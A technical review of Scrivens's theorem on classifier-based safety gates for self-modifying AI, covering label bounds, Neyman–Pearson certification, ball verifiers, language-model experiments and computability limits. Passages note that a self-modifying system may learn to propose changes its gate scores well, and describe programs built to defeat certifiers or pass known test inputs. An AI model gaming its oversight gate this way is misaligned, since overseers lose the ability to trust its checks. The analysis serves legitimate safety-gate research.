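Learning theory gives lower bounds on the number of labels needed. Even if some rule in the family is perfect, any learning method needs on the order of d/ε labels in the worst case to reach an error rate of ε, where d is the family's VC dimension.

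The standard proof constructs a hard case. With d = 11, there are 11 combinations of features that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose one is common, the other ten equally share a total probability of 4ε, and a coin flip decides whether each rare combination is safe or unsafe. The gate can only guess the labels of combinations missing from its training data. If that data includes no more than five of the ten rare combinations, the rest have a total probability of at least 2ε. The gate guesses wrong on half of these on average, which gives an expected error rate of at least ε. Covering more than five requires more than five rare examples, and collecting those takes more than about 5/(4ε) labels. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 125 labels.

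If no rule in the family is perfect, the lower bound rises to the order of d/ε². In the hard case, each combination is safe almost exactly half the time, and training has to determine whether it is safe slightly more or slightly less often than that. Detecting a difference of about ε from one half takes on the order of 1/ε² labels per combination, for the same reason that detecting a rise from 50% to 51% took so many samples.

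But in this bound, ε is the excess error, the difference between the gate's error rate and that of the best rule in its family. When safe and unsafe modifications overlap in their features, more labels can remove only this excess. Even the best rule is wrong nearly half the time in the hard case.

The d/ε² bound therefore doesn't justify Scrivens's formula, which is about the total error. If some rule in the family has a total error of ε/2 or less, standard results show that about d/ε labels are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the best rule's error is above ε, no number of labels is enough.

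The gate can still reduce its false acceptance rate by rejecting more modifications. If the features are normally distributed and overlap as much as in Scrivens's simulation, the best gate with a false acceptance rate of 1% accepts 3.4% of safe modifications, and the best gate with a rate of 0.1% accepts 0.5%. More labels help set the right threshold, but they don't improve this trade-off.

Even the d/ε bound is weaker than it looks for a particular system, because it uses a different hard distribution for each number of labels, while the error on any one distribution may fall exponentially as labels are added (Hanneke, Shafer and Tolstikhin, 2022). In the earlier example, the ten rare combinations become rarer as ε shrinks. If their total probability stayed at 4% instead, the share of modifications with unfamiliar features would fall to about 0.07% after 1,000 labels and to practically nothing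 after 5,000. So the bound proves that no learning method can be guaranteed to manage with fewer labels for every possible mix of modifications, but it doesn't prove that a system with a stable mix will ever run short.

### Certifying false acceptance alone

Neyman–Pearson classification keeps the rate of one type of error below a set limit while minimizing the rate of the other. For a safety gate, the limit applies to false acceptance, and the aim is to reject as few safe modifications as possible.

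In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) describe a way to set the threshold for any classifier that produces a score. They train the classifier on part of the data and set the threshold using its scores on held-out unsafe examples. The strictest threshold the method offers is the highest of these scores. With m held-out examples, the false acceptance rate at that threshold exceeds ε with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, as in the zero-failure formula for rare behaviour. Keeping that probability at or below η therefore takes about ln(1/η)/ε held-out unsafe examples.

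With ε and η both at 5%, the minimum is 59 held-out unsafe examples. An ε of 10% with an η of 5% needs 29, and an ε of 5% with an η of 10% needs 45. These last two figures are swapped in the paper. The formula does not include the VC dimension, so the minimum is the same for a simple linear gate and a large neural network.

More examples allow a lower threshold, which lets more safe modifications through. With 500 held-out unsafe examples and both limits at 5%, the gate may accept up to 16 of them. Many users of classifiers would allow 25, which is exactly 5%. When Tong and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated data sets, the true rate stayed below 5% only about half the time. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses Tong and colleagues' own method, with both limits set to 10% by default, which requires only 22 examples.

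Other methods cannot do much better than this minimum without assumptions about the data, although Tong and colleagues present it as a limit of their own method. Suppose all m unsafe examples have the same features, and the gate accepts a modification with some other features. If slightly more than ε of all unsafe modifications had those other features, the same m examples would still be drawn with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. So unless m reaches the minimum, a gate has to reject every modification with different features to guarantee, for every distribution, that it accepts at most ε of unsafe modifications.

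*Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, 2018) avoids the minimum sample size by assuming that the features are normally distributed, so the gate can estimate the tail from a few examples. But the real tail may be heavier, and a small sample would rarely reveal this. If unsafe scores are normally distributed, a threshold four standard deviations above their average lets through 0.003% of unsafe modifications. If they follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the same threshold lets through 0.18%, more than 50 times as many.

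Unsafe examples may be the hardest to find. Tong and colleagues applied their method to data from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities around the world. Of 6,365 observations, only 60 preceded the start of a state-led mass killing. With 30 of those held out, the method cannot certify a miss rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence. Similarly, if the laboratory makes one update a week and one in ten is unsafe, it would need more than 11 years to collect 59 unsafe examples.

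Labelling errors add to the problem. The laboratory's test of 3,000 responses mislabels about 4% of updates, whether their rate is 2% or 3%. If 90% of updates have a rate of 2% and the rest have a rate of 3%, about 27% of the updates labelled "unsafe" are really safe. Even a perfect gate would accept those, so the method would raise the threshold until the gate rejected most of them. Labelling for certification therefore needs a stricter test, with more responses, than an ordinary release decision.

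The gate also needs safe examples, to learn which modifications it can let through. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, proved that in the worst case this takes on the order of d/γ² safe examples, where γ is the gap between the gate's safe acceptance rate and the best rate its family can achieve under the same limit. Their result covers every family with a VC dimension of at least 3. With d = 11 and a gap of five percentage points, the gate needs on the order of 4,400 safe examples. This number does not grow as the schedule tightens, but a five-point gap means little once the best achievable safe acceptance rate is below 5%.

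### When the labels run out

Both corrected requirements grow in proportion to 1/ε, so at step n they are of the order of a·n^p/c. Here a is d for learning and ln(1/η) for certification. They overtake a supply of kn labels near step

(ck/a)^(1/(p−1)).

The table gives the last step at which the system has enough labels, with c = 1, d = 11, k = 500 and η = 5%. The first two columns of results leave out constant factors, and the last column applies if all 500 new labels at each step are held-out unsafe examples.

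| p | Scrivens's rate, d/ε² | Learning, d/ε | Certification, ln(1/η)/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 24 | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10²² |
| 1.5 | 6 | 2,066 | 27,900 |
| 2 | 3 | 45 | 166 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

For p = 2, the correction moves the shortage from step 4 to step 46, by which time the schedule allows a false acceptance rate of less than 0.05%. Certification alone runs short at step 167, or at step 17 if only one new label in ten is an unsafe example. The 5% applies to each step separately. For 95% confidence in the whole series, the laboratory can give each successive step a smaller share of the 5%, as Wu and colleagues do with their error budget. Certification then runs short at step 47.

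The shortage still comes eventually for every p above 1. No other schedule with a finite total avoids it either, because a system that always has enough labels must allow a false acceptance rate of at least a/(kn) at step n. Those rates add up without limit, like the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …

But these rates add up very slowly. Suppose the laboratory drops the schedule and accepts the lowest rate that its labels support at each step. With d = 11 and k = 500, the d/ε rate gives 0.022/n at step n. If every proposal is unsafe, the expected number of unsafe modifications accepted over a million steps is then about 0.32, compared with nearly 300 under Scrivens's rate. The shortage under the d/ε rate therefore rules out a finite total over an endless series, but it hardly matters over any series a laboratory is likely to run.

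One version of this calculation needs no unknown constants. Suppose the gate accepts only modifications that score higher than all m held-out unsafe examples. A new unsafe modification from the same distribution is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1, so the gate accepts it with probability 1/(m + 1). If 500 new held-out unsafe examples are added at each step, these probabilities add up to about 0.03 over a million steps, compared with 0.29 if 50 are added. However, the threshold keeps rising, so the gate also accepts fewer and fewer safe modifications, at a rate that depends on how much the scores of safe and unsafe modifications overlap.

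### What relieves the shortage

Collecting labels faster helps more than Scrivens's formula implies. For p = 2, under the d/ε rate, doubling k doubles the number of steps before labels run short, but under Scrivens's formula it adds only about 26%. An initial stock helps less because it does not grow. Starting with 10,000 extra labels moves the last step with enough labels from 45 to 60. A laboratory could also produce unsafe examples on purpose, for instance by fine-tuning copies of the assistant on harmful data, which would be much quicker than waiting for unsafe updates. But the certificate would then cover only unsafe modifications of that kind, and an accidental fault in a routine update may look quite different.

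A simpler gate needs fewer labels. With a threshold on a single fixed score, d falls from 11 to 1 and the last adequate step for p = 2 rises from 45 to 500. Kalan and Kpotufe found that such one-sided thresholds also reduce the number of safe examples needed from the order of d/γ² to the order of d/γ at most, and sometimes to none. For example, if the distribution of unsafe scores is known and smooth, the best threshold is the lowest one that meets the false acceptance limit, which can be found without any safe examples. But a single score may separate safe and unsafe modifications much less well than ten features do.

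Lowering p delays the shortage the most, but with c fixed it also allows more risk. With c = 1, the rates add up to about 1.6 for p = 2 and 10.6 for p = 1.1. Reducing c to about 0.16 brings the total for p = 1.1 down to 1.6, and at the d/ε rate the shortage is still about 300 million steps away. This schedule is stricter than the p = 2 schedule at the start and looser later, which suits a gate whose stock of labels is growing.

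All these figures assume that old labels stay useful. Scrivens's supply of kn counts every label since the first step, and Tong and colleagues require all the examples in a class to be independent draws from one distribution. A system that changes itself may propose quite different modifications at step 45 than at step 3, and it may learn to propose ones that the gate scores well. If only the labels from the last ten steps still apply, the supply stops growing at 5,000 labels. For p = 2, the supply is then adequate under the d/ε rate only through step 21, instead of step 45. The lowest rate the labels support also stops falling, at 0.22%, so the risk grows by about 2.2 for every thousand steps.

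Older labels can still help train the scoring function, as long as the laboratory sets the threshold with recent unsafe examples. If the scores are out of date, the gate will reject more safe modifications than necessary, but the limit on false acceptance still holds. The recent examples have to come from the same distribution as the unsafe modifications the gate will face next, and at one update a week the laboratory would struggle to collect even 59 such examples.

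## What no classifier can do even with unlimited data

Even with unlimited labels, the laboratory's gate would make mistakes wherever safe and unsafe modifications have the same features. Scrivens's main theorem concerns the mistakes this overlap causes over an endless series of decisions.

### The two conditions

Let δₙ be the false acceptance rate at the nth modification and TPRₙ the safe acceptance rate. Scrivens requires two things of a gate:

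Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞.

The sum of the δₙ is the expected number of unsafe modifications the gate would accept if every proposal were unsafe. If the sum is finite, the gate will almost certainly accept only finitely many, but it may still accept some. With δₙ = 1/(2n²), for example, the sum is 0.82, but the gate has only a 36% chance of never accepting an unsafe modification if every proposal is unsafe and the decisions are independent.

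The sum of the TPRₙ is the expected number of safe modifications the gate would accept if every proposal were safe. Requiring this sum to be infinite rules out gates that eventually reject almost everything.

A gate can easily meet either condition alone, by rejecting every modification or accepting every one. A gate with a fixed threshold usually fails the risk condition, because a constant δ of 0.1% adds up to one expected unsafe acceptance per thousand unsafe proposals. To meet both conditions, the gate therefore has to become stricter over time while still accepting safe modifications.

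The risk condition does not account for how often unsafe proposals occur. If the system proposed them more and more rarely, even a constant δ could keep the expected number of unsafe acceptances finite.

### The proof by Hölder's inequality

Let r(x) be the likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of the features x among safe modifications divided by their frequency among unsafe ones. The theorem assumes overlap, meaning that any set of features with positive probability among safe modifications also has positive probability among unsafe ones. Let A be the set of features the gate accepts, and let E⁻ be the average over unsafe modifications.

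1. The safe acceptance rate is the average of r(x) over unsafe modifications, counting only those in A: TPR = E⁻[r(x)·1_A(x)], where 1_A(x) is 1 inside A and 0 outside.
2. Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. For any α above 1, it gives TPR ≤ (E⁻[r^α])^(1/α) · (E⁻[1_A])^(1−1/α).
3. The average of 1_A over unsafe modifications is δ. With β = 1 − 1/α and C = (E⁻[r^α])^(1/α), the inequality becomes TPR ≤ C·δ^β. Neither C nor β depends on the gate.
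4. Under a power-law schedule, δₙ is at most c/n^p with p above 1. The TPRₙ then add up to at most C·c^β·Σ 1/n^(pβ), which is finite if pβ is above 1.

The last step requires an α above p/(p − 1) for which C is finite, and C is finite only if very high likelihood ratios are rare enough. The inequality in step 3 is standard, and *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) calls it "probability preservation". Scrivens's contribution is to apply it to a whole series of decisions.

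If the features follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart, which Scrivens calls a separation of 1, and α = 3, then C is 2.72 and β is 2/3. Under the schedule 0.1/n², the gate would then accept at most about 2.1 safe modifications on average, however long the series runs.

Retraining the gate along the way does not help, because the inequality holds for whatever set of features the gate accepts at each step. Combining several classifiers does not help either, since the combination also accepts some set of features.

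The theorem also covers safe and unsafe distributions that change over time, if a single limit on C holds at every step. Scrivens adds the condition p > α for this case, but the algebra requires only p > α/(α − 1), the same condition as before.

### The counting proof

Scrivens's other proof avoids Hölder's inequality. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best gate accepts the modifications with the highest likelihood ratios. For a given safe modification, let U be the share of unsafe modifications with a higher ratio, meaning that they look even safer. The best gate accepts the modification at step n only if U is below δₙ = c/n^p, which means only while

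n < (c/U)^(1/p).

Under the schedule 0.1/n², a safe modification with a U of one in 100,000 would pass only during the first 100 steps. The sum of the TPRₙ is the number of steps at which a safe modification would pass, averaged over all safe modifications, so it is at most c^(1/p) times the average of U^(−1/p).

For a separation of 1 and p = 2, Scrivens reports a limit of 1.76 from counting and 2.03 from Hölder's inequality. These figures match the schedule 0.1/n². A direct calculation for that schedule shows the best possible gate would accept only about 1.2 safe modifications on average.

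The counting theorem is too broad as stated because it requires a finite C for only some α above 1. Suppose the scores of unsafe modifications are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the scores of safe modifications are distributed as the square of such a uniform variable. A gate that accepts scores below δ then accepts safe modifications at a rate of √δ. C is finite for every α below 2, so this pair of distributions satisfies the theorem's condition. But under the schedule 0.1/n², TPRₙ is 0.32/n, which has an infinite sum, so the gate meets both of Scrivens's conditions. The Hölder theorem correctly excludes this pair because it requires an α above 2 when p = 2.

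### A ceiling for a finite series

For a series of N modifications, Scrivens fixes a total risk budget B, the most that the false acceptance rates may add up to. The best gate gets less and less extra safe acceptance from each increase in δ, so it does best by dividing the budget evenly. The most it can achieve is

N · TPR(B/N),

where TPR(δ) is the best safe acceptance rate at a false acceptance rate of δ. For bell curves with separation Δ, TPR(δ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

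With N = 1,000,000 and B = 1, the gate may accept one unsafe modification in a million. This puts its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average and 3.75 above the safe average. Only 0.0087% of safe modifications score that high, so the gate accepts about 87 in a million steps, even if every proposal is safe. Scrivens compares this with a verifier that accepts half of all proposals, which would be 500,000.

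The next table applies the same formula to other feature distributions, with B = 1.

| Steps | Bell curves, separation 1 | Bell curves, separation 5 | Pair with TPR = √δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 99.6 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 9,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 597,000 | 1,000 |

For bell curves with any fixed separation, the ceiling eventually grows more slowly than any power of N. Scrivens calls the result universal because it holds for every risk schedule, but growth this slow depends on the bell curves. Overlap alone guarantees only that the ceiling grows more slowly than N. For example, if TPR were δ^0.1, the ceiling would be about 250,000 at a million steps.

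At a separation of 5, the classifier's ceiling over a million steps is higher than the 500,000 that Scrivens gives for the verifier. So for any series of realistic length, the quality of the features matters more than whether the gate is a classifier.

### Schedules that escape the theorem

The schedule δₙ = 1/(n ln² n), starting at n = 2, has a finite total of about 2.1 but is not a power law. It shrinks more slowly than 1/n^p for every p above 1. Raising it to a power β below 1 gives 1/(n^β ln^(2β) n), which has an infinite sum, so Hölder's inequality puts no finite limit on the number of safe acceptances.

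For bell curves, the best classifier satisfies both conditions under this schedule. Scrivens writes only that it may, and an infinite upper limit does not prove that any gate can reach it. At a separation of 1 and small δ, TPR is roughly 0.6·δ·exp(√(2 ln(1/δ))). Under this schedule the exponential factor eventually outgrows ln² n, so TPRₙ eventually exceeds 1/n. Since the sum of 1/n is infinite, the sum of TPRₙ is too.

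Such schedules work because each safe acceptance adds less risk as the gate gets stricter. At a δ of one in a million, the gate accepts safe modifications 87 times as often as unsafe ones, so one expected safe acceptance takes about 11,500 steps and adds 0.0115 to the total risk. At a δ of one in a trillion, the next expected safe acceptance adds only about 0.00125 but takes around 1.25 billion steps. Lowering δ this way lets the gate accept infinitely many safe modifications at a finite total risk.

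The same approach works for any pair of distributions whose likelihood ratio has no upper limit. If the ratio has a limit, no schedule can keep the total risk finite while the total of the TPRₙ grows without limit. For example, if no features are more than 50 times as common among safe modifications as among unsafe ones, TPR is at most 50δ, so the total of the TPRₙ is at most 50 times the total risk. Even when the approach works, it is of little practical use, because the ceiling for a finite series still applies and the waiting times soon become absurdly long.

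### Is the exponent the best possible?

For bell curves, a valid bound can have a larger exponent than β = 2/(2 + Δ²), which corresponds to α = 1 + 2/Δ² and equals the 2/3 used above when the separation is 1. Scrivens also claims that no larger exponent is possible, but the argument relies on bell curves, for which C is finite at every α. With a separation of 1, setting α to 10 gives the valid bound TPR ≤ 90·δ^0.9. When δ is one in a trillion, this bound limits TPR to 1.4 in a billion, while the bound with an exponent of 2/3 limits it to 27 in a billion. The true value is about 0.8 in a billion.

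For bell curves, the best α depends on δ. It is √(2 ln(1/δ))/Δ, which turns the bound into

TPR ≤ δ · exp(Δ√(2 ln(1/δ)) − Δ²/2).

At one in a trillion this gives about 1.0 in a billion, close to the true value. *RDP-GAN* (2020), a paper on private data generation, proves a bound of the same form by choosing α according to the probability in the same way. Scrivens's own appendix shows that the exponent of the best gate approaches 1 as δ shrinks, which is evidence against 2/3 being optimal.

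A weaker version of the claim is true. If we know only that C is below some limit for one particular α, the exponent 1 − 1/α is the best possible. This can be shown using pairs with heavier tails than bell curves, though not using bell curves themselves. For the earlier pair with TPR = √δ, C is finite for every α below 2, and no bound with an exponent above ½ is valid. The mistake does not affect the main theorem, because the correct bound for bell curves is stricter.

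### The proposed escape: a proven safe radius

Scrivens argues that the impossibility applies to classification and not to verification, where a gate accepts a modification only after proving it safe. The example is a ball verifier for a neural network that steers a robot around obstacles. The reference parameters θ₀ keep the robot at least a distance m from every obstacle in a fixed list of test scenarios. L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how far the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The gate accepts new parameters θ only if

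‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L.

Within this radius, the path shifts by less than L · (m/L) = m, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle in any of those scenarios, and the false acceptance rate is exactly zero. If the system keeps proposing small changes around θ₀, a fixed share of them fall inside the ball, so the number of accepted modifications grows without limit and both conditions hold.

The second condition, however, depends on how many modifications the system accepts, not on how far they move it. A system confined to one ball can accept infinitely many modifications without moving farther than m/L from where it started. To go farther, it has to test a new reference point and build a new ball around it, which Scrivens calls ball chaining.

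### Why the overlap assumption fails for the ball

The ball contains safe modifications and no unsafe ones. The overlap assumption rules this out, so the assumption is false in parameter space whenever such a ball exists and the system sometimes proposes changes inside it. It is false there even without such a ball, because Scrivens assumes that the parameters fully determine whether a modification is safe, and so no set of parameters can be both safe and unsafe.

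Overlap can appear only when a gate replaces the parameters with a summary. For example, if the summary is the average of all the parameters, a safe modification and an unsafe one can easily have the same average, and no classifier that sees only the average can tell them apart. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) states that the Rényi divergence, from which Scrivens calculates C, is infinite for distributions without overlap, and that processing the data can reduce it but never increase it.

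A different summary can preserve the difference between safe and unsafe modifications. A classifier that uses only the distance from θ₀ and accepts distances below m/L makes exactly the same decisions as the ball verifier. The theorem applies to every accept-or-reject rule, however its designer found it, so it cannot rule out this classifier without also ruling out the verifier. It limits how well a gate can do when its features hide the difference between safe and unsafe modifications.

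Scrivens replies that a verifier still differs from a classifier because its false acceptance rate is proven to be zero, while a classifier's error rate is estimated from data. Better engineering can remove any uncertainty in the value of L that the proof relies on, but no amount of training can remove a classifier's errors when the features overlap. Scrivens also accepts that the theorem does not apply to perfectly separable features, or to systems that restrict their modifications to an already verified region.

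The reply is right that proofs have an advantage. A classifier trained on examples might learn a radius close to m/L, but the examples alone could never establish that its false acceptance rate is exactly zero. This affects how the laboratory comes to trust the rule, but the theorem is about what any rule can achieve with given features, and in that respect the two kinds of gate are equal.

### The experiments with classifiers

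*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested 18 classifier configurations on a 240-parameter controller that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. Three were purpose-built gates. The other 15 each combined a standard method, such as a random forest or neural network, with one of three feature sets: 13 summary statistics, the 240 raw parameters, or both.

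Scrivens reports that all 18 classifiers failed the two conditions. A small network trained once on 200 examples accepted an average of 37% of unsafe modifications and 42% of safe ones over 500 steps. A version retrained every 50 steps accepted 2% of unsafe modifications and 1% of safe ones, and rejected everything after step 42. A deep network given the raw parameters labelled all its training examples correctly, but in use its false acceptance rates added up to 52 and its safe acceptance rates to 66.

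These results show that the classifiers were poor, but they cannot confirm the theorem, because no finite run can show that a sum diverges. A gate with a fixed threshold and a constant error rate fails the risk condition by definition, however accurate it is. A relevant test would tighten the threshold on a schedule and measure how many safe modifications still got through.

The theorem also does not explain why the classifiers that used raw parameters failed. Safe and unsafe modifications do not overlap in those features, so a perfect rule exists, but the classifiers did not find it from 1,000 examples. They had too little data or used an unsuitable method.

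Scrivens also measured the separation on three simulated robots, with 496 to 1,824 parameters, and found values between 0.059 and 0.091. Such features would be almost useless to a gate that relied only on the difference between the averages. If the data follow bell curves, the best gate at a separation of 0.091 and a false acceptance rate of 1% accepts about 1.3% of safe modifications.

The safe and unsafe distributions can have similar averages without overlapping. If safe parameters lie close to θ₀ and unsafe ones lie farther out in every direction, both groups have the same average. Their separation is then zero, but distance from θ₀ distinguishes them perfectly. A ball verifier works best in this situation.

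Another experiment used artificial bell-curve data with separations of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. At a separation of 2, the best classifier accepted 18.5% of unsafe modifications and 86.4% of safe ones, and Scrivens again counted this as a failure because the error rate was constant. By Scrivens's formula, a stricter gate could accept up to 95 safe modifications in 500 steps with a total risk of 1, which the paper compares with 500 for the ball verifier. But on these data, every region that contains safe modifications also contains unsafe ones, so no ball could have a false acceptance rate of zero.

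### The experiments with the ball verifier

For the 240-parameter controller, the margin m was 0.326 and the estimate of L was 44.57, which gave a ball of radius 0.0073. All 200 random modifications tested inside the ball were safe. In one run, the gate accepted all 500 proposed modifications, with no false acceptances.

The comparison with the classifiers is unfair because the ball verifier was tested on much smaller modifications. Its proposals were typically 0.005 long, well inside the radius, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well. The classifiers were tested on modifications about 30 times as large, of which only about 19% were safe. When Scrivens gave the ball verifier proposals of that size, it accepted none.

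The method worked in tests on controllers with 84 to 17,408 parameters. Scrivens calculated L analytically for these controllers instead of estimating it, and therefore calls the zero false acceptance rate unconditional. The calculated limits are very conservative. For the largest controller, the radius was 0.00003, compared with 0.0238 from the estimated L. Scrivens bases the recommended modification sizes on the estimated radius, so most modifications of that size would fall far outside the ball where the guarantee is proven.

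Within a single ball, guided changes improved the 240-parameter controller's performance by about 3% and used 95% of the radius. Chaining ten balls raised the improvement to about 10%, but the safety margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 in the run Scrivens reports in detail. In a harder test with a simulated arm and obstacles, one of five runs produced six false acceptances in 400 checks. The radius in that test relied on an estimate of L, and the proof doesn't guarantee safety if the estimate is wrong.

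The largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, by training about 1.3 million added weights for 200 steps. The gate accepted a step without further checks if the step stayed inside the current ball. Otherwise, the gate ran a safety test with ten adversarial prompts and built a new ball if the model passed. Of the 200 steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball, and the model passed the safety test on the other 42.

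Scrivens then repeated the run with 50 prompts. The ball covered 151 steps, but the model failed 20 of the 49 safety tests and did not count as safe at the end of the run. Scrivens concludes that the mechanism works with any safety test, since the ball covered a similar share of steps both times. That share measures how much testing the ball saves, not whether the accepted models were safe.

The radius in this experiment is also doubtful. Scrivens divided a margin of 1.0, apparently the share of prompts passed, by an estimated Lipschitz constant of 90.59. But a score of 0.98, or one failure in 50 prompts, already counted as unsafe, so the margin was at most 0.02. By the same formula, the radius is then at most one-fiftieth as large. The pass rate may also have no Lipschitz constant, because a tiny change in the parameters can switch one word of a response and make the rate jump.

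Scrivens acknowledges that the guarantee for language models depends on estimated constants and that ten prompts do not establish safety for real use. There is an analytical limit for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but for a model of this size it allows only about two training steps in each ball.

### Limits from computability theory

Scrivens's theorem assumes that the gate has unlimited computing power but sees only some features. Results from computability theory instead assume that the gate can read the entire program, and they address whether any algorithm could decide correctly. They involve no sampling or probabilities.

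*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) treats self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. It shows that, for a broad class of such rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will leave its safety status unchanged.

The proof uses the fact that no algorithm can decide for every computation whether it ever finishes (the halting problem). It starts with a safe program q whose successor is unsafe. For any computation, we can construct a program that first runs the computation and then behaves like q. If the computation finishes, the program is safe and its successor is unsafe. If it never finishes, neither the program nor its successor produces an answer, so both count as unsafe. An algorithm that could always tell whether a modification changes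 a program's safety status would therefore solve the halting problem.

Whether an algorithm can tell if a program known to be safe will stay safe depends on how the program is modified. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can, but this does not follow, because the prediction is trivial in the paper's own example. There, "safe" means answering every input, and the modification removes the answers to all inputs except 0, so every safe program becomes unsafe. The conclusion does hold for some other modification rules, such as one that produces a safe program only if a part of the original that has never run would finish.

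Another theorem in the paper states that any gate that accepts every system that passes a finite set of tests can keep accepting a system that is always unsafe. The unsafe system in the proof answers the tested inputs correctly and all others incorrectly. Building it requires knowing the test inputs in advance, so the theorem does not contradict the guarantees that the laboratory gets from prompts it draws at random after the model is final.

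A gate can also be useful despite undecidability if it may reject programs it cannot classify. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no list of machine-checkable rules can certify every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one. Given a list that certifies no unsafe programs, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and misbehaves if it finds one. The list cannot certify this program, because the program would then be unsafe, so the program never finds a certificate and never misbehaves. For gates that approve improvements, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) constructs a similar candidate that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it.

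A list that misses some safe programs can still certify many others and no unsafe ones. The ball verifier is this kind of gate, since it rejects every safe modification outside its radius. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction came from programs written to defeat the gate and was not typical of random ones.

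## Which limit applies to a given gate

A test of one update becomes more accurate with every response, yet Scrivens's theorem limits even a gate with unlimited data. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of data. The test uses fresh responses from the updated model. The gate in the theorem can have complete information about safe and unsafe modifications in general, but it has only one observation of each new modification, made through fixed features.

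### Two limits in a different order

Suppose a gate can collect m independent responses from each modification and give each response a safety score. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and safe modifications score higher than unsafe ones by Δ on average. Averaging m scores shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√m but leaves the gap at Δ, so the two kinds of modification are now Δ√m standard deviations apart. The best gate with false acceptance rate δ therefore has a safe acceptance rate of

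TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ√m),

which for m = 1 is the formula that Scrivens uses for bell curves.

The table gives the safe acceptance rate for Δ = 0.1 under the risk schedule δ = 1/n², where n is the modification's place in the series.

| Responses per modification | 10th modification | 1,000th | 1,000,000th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.0002% | under 0.0001% |
| 300 | 28% | 0.13% | under 0.0001% |
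| 3,000 | 99.9% | 77% | 6% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The finite-sample results describe the columns. For any one modification, the laboratory can bring the rate as close to 100% as it likes by sampling more responses, and the error rates shrink exponentially with the number of responses. For example, if the threshold is halfway between the two averages, each error rate is 0.3% with 3,000 responses and 0.005% with 6,000.

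Scrivens's theorem applies to each row. Fixing m also fixes the separation, so the rate eventually falls towards zero and the expected number of safe acceptances is finite. This is true even in the last row, although the rate there stays above one half until around the 10³³rd modification.

### A test that grows with the series

A gate can also collect more responses as the series goes on, which neither a row nor a column describes. To keep the safe acceptance rate at one half, Δ√m has to equal −Φ⁻¹(δ). For small δ, the square of Φ⁻¹(δ) is roughly 2 ln(1/δ), so under the schedule δ = 1/n^p the gate needs about

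m ≈ 2p · ln(n) / Δ²

responses for the nth modification. With Δ = 0.1 and p = 2, the 1,000th modification needs about 2,260 responses by the exact quantile (the approximation gives 2,760), and the millionth needs about 4,950.

Such a gate meets both of Scrivens's conditions. Its false acceptance rates add up to about 1.6, while the sum of its safe acceptance rates grows by 0.5 at every step. The first 1,000 modifications take about 1.9 million responses in total. The number of responses per modification grows only logarithmically, for the same reason that a longer series adds so few responses to each test under an error budget.

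Scrivens does not make this calculation, which depends on the strong assumptions that the responses are independent and that the gap between safe and unsafe modifications stays at Δ throughout the series. The assumption of bell curves matters less, because the Chernoff–Stein lemma gives a general requirement of about ln(1/δ)/D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a safe model's responses from an unsafe model's. This requirement also grows with the logarithm of n.

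The theorem still holds, but its inequality no longer restricts the gate. It limits the safe acceptance rate to C·δ^β, and C grows with the separation. For α = 3, C is exp(Δ²m), or about 6.5 billion at the 1,000th modification. The limit is then 650,000, although no rate can exceed 1. Extra responses improve the gate's trade-off curve, while adjusting the threshold only moves the gate along the same curve.

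The laboratory's numbers are less favourable than the example's because a single response is weaker evidence. If the laboratory tests every update with 3,000 responses and accepts those with 60 or fewer unacceptable ones, it accepts 53% of unchanged models and about 0.043% of models that give unacceptable responses at a 3% rate. That 0.043% is low enough to meet the 1/n² schedule through the 48th update, or for most of a year of weekly updates. At the 480th update, the laboratory would need about 5,200 responses to meet the schedule and still accept half of the unchanged models.

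Wald's sequential test further reduces the number of responses needed. The strength of evidence needed to accept a modification grows with n, but the strength needed to reject one stays fixed if the gate is allowed to reject half of the safe ones. For the 1,000th modification in the example with Δ = 0.1, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 1,240 responses if the modification is safe and 140 if it is unsafe.

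Scrivens presents the theorem as support for the intuition that "you can't test your way to safety over unbounded iterations" and treats red-team evaluations as the closest practical equivalent of the gates the theorem covers. Whether the comparison is fair depends on the evaluation. A fixed list of prompts, answered at temperature zero, gives practically the same result every time it is run on the same model, so the result is a fixed feature of that model. New prompts drawn for each update provide new evidence, and the laboratory can draw as many as the schedule requires.

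### The same dispute about AI-written text

Researchers had a similar argument in 2023 about whether software can detect AI-written text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that a detector's AUC is at most

½ + TV − TV²/2,

where TV is the total variation distance between AI-written and human-written text. At a distance of 0.1, the limit is 0.595, not far above the 0.5 of guessing. They expected detection to become harder as language models improved, and their estimates of the distance for four GPT-2 models fell as the models got larger.

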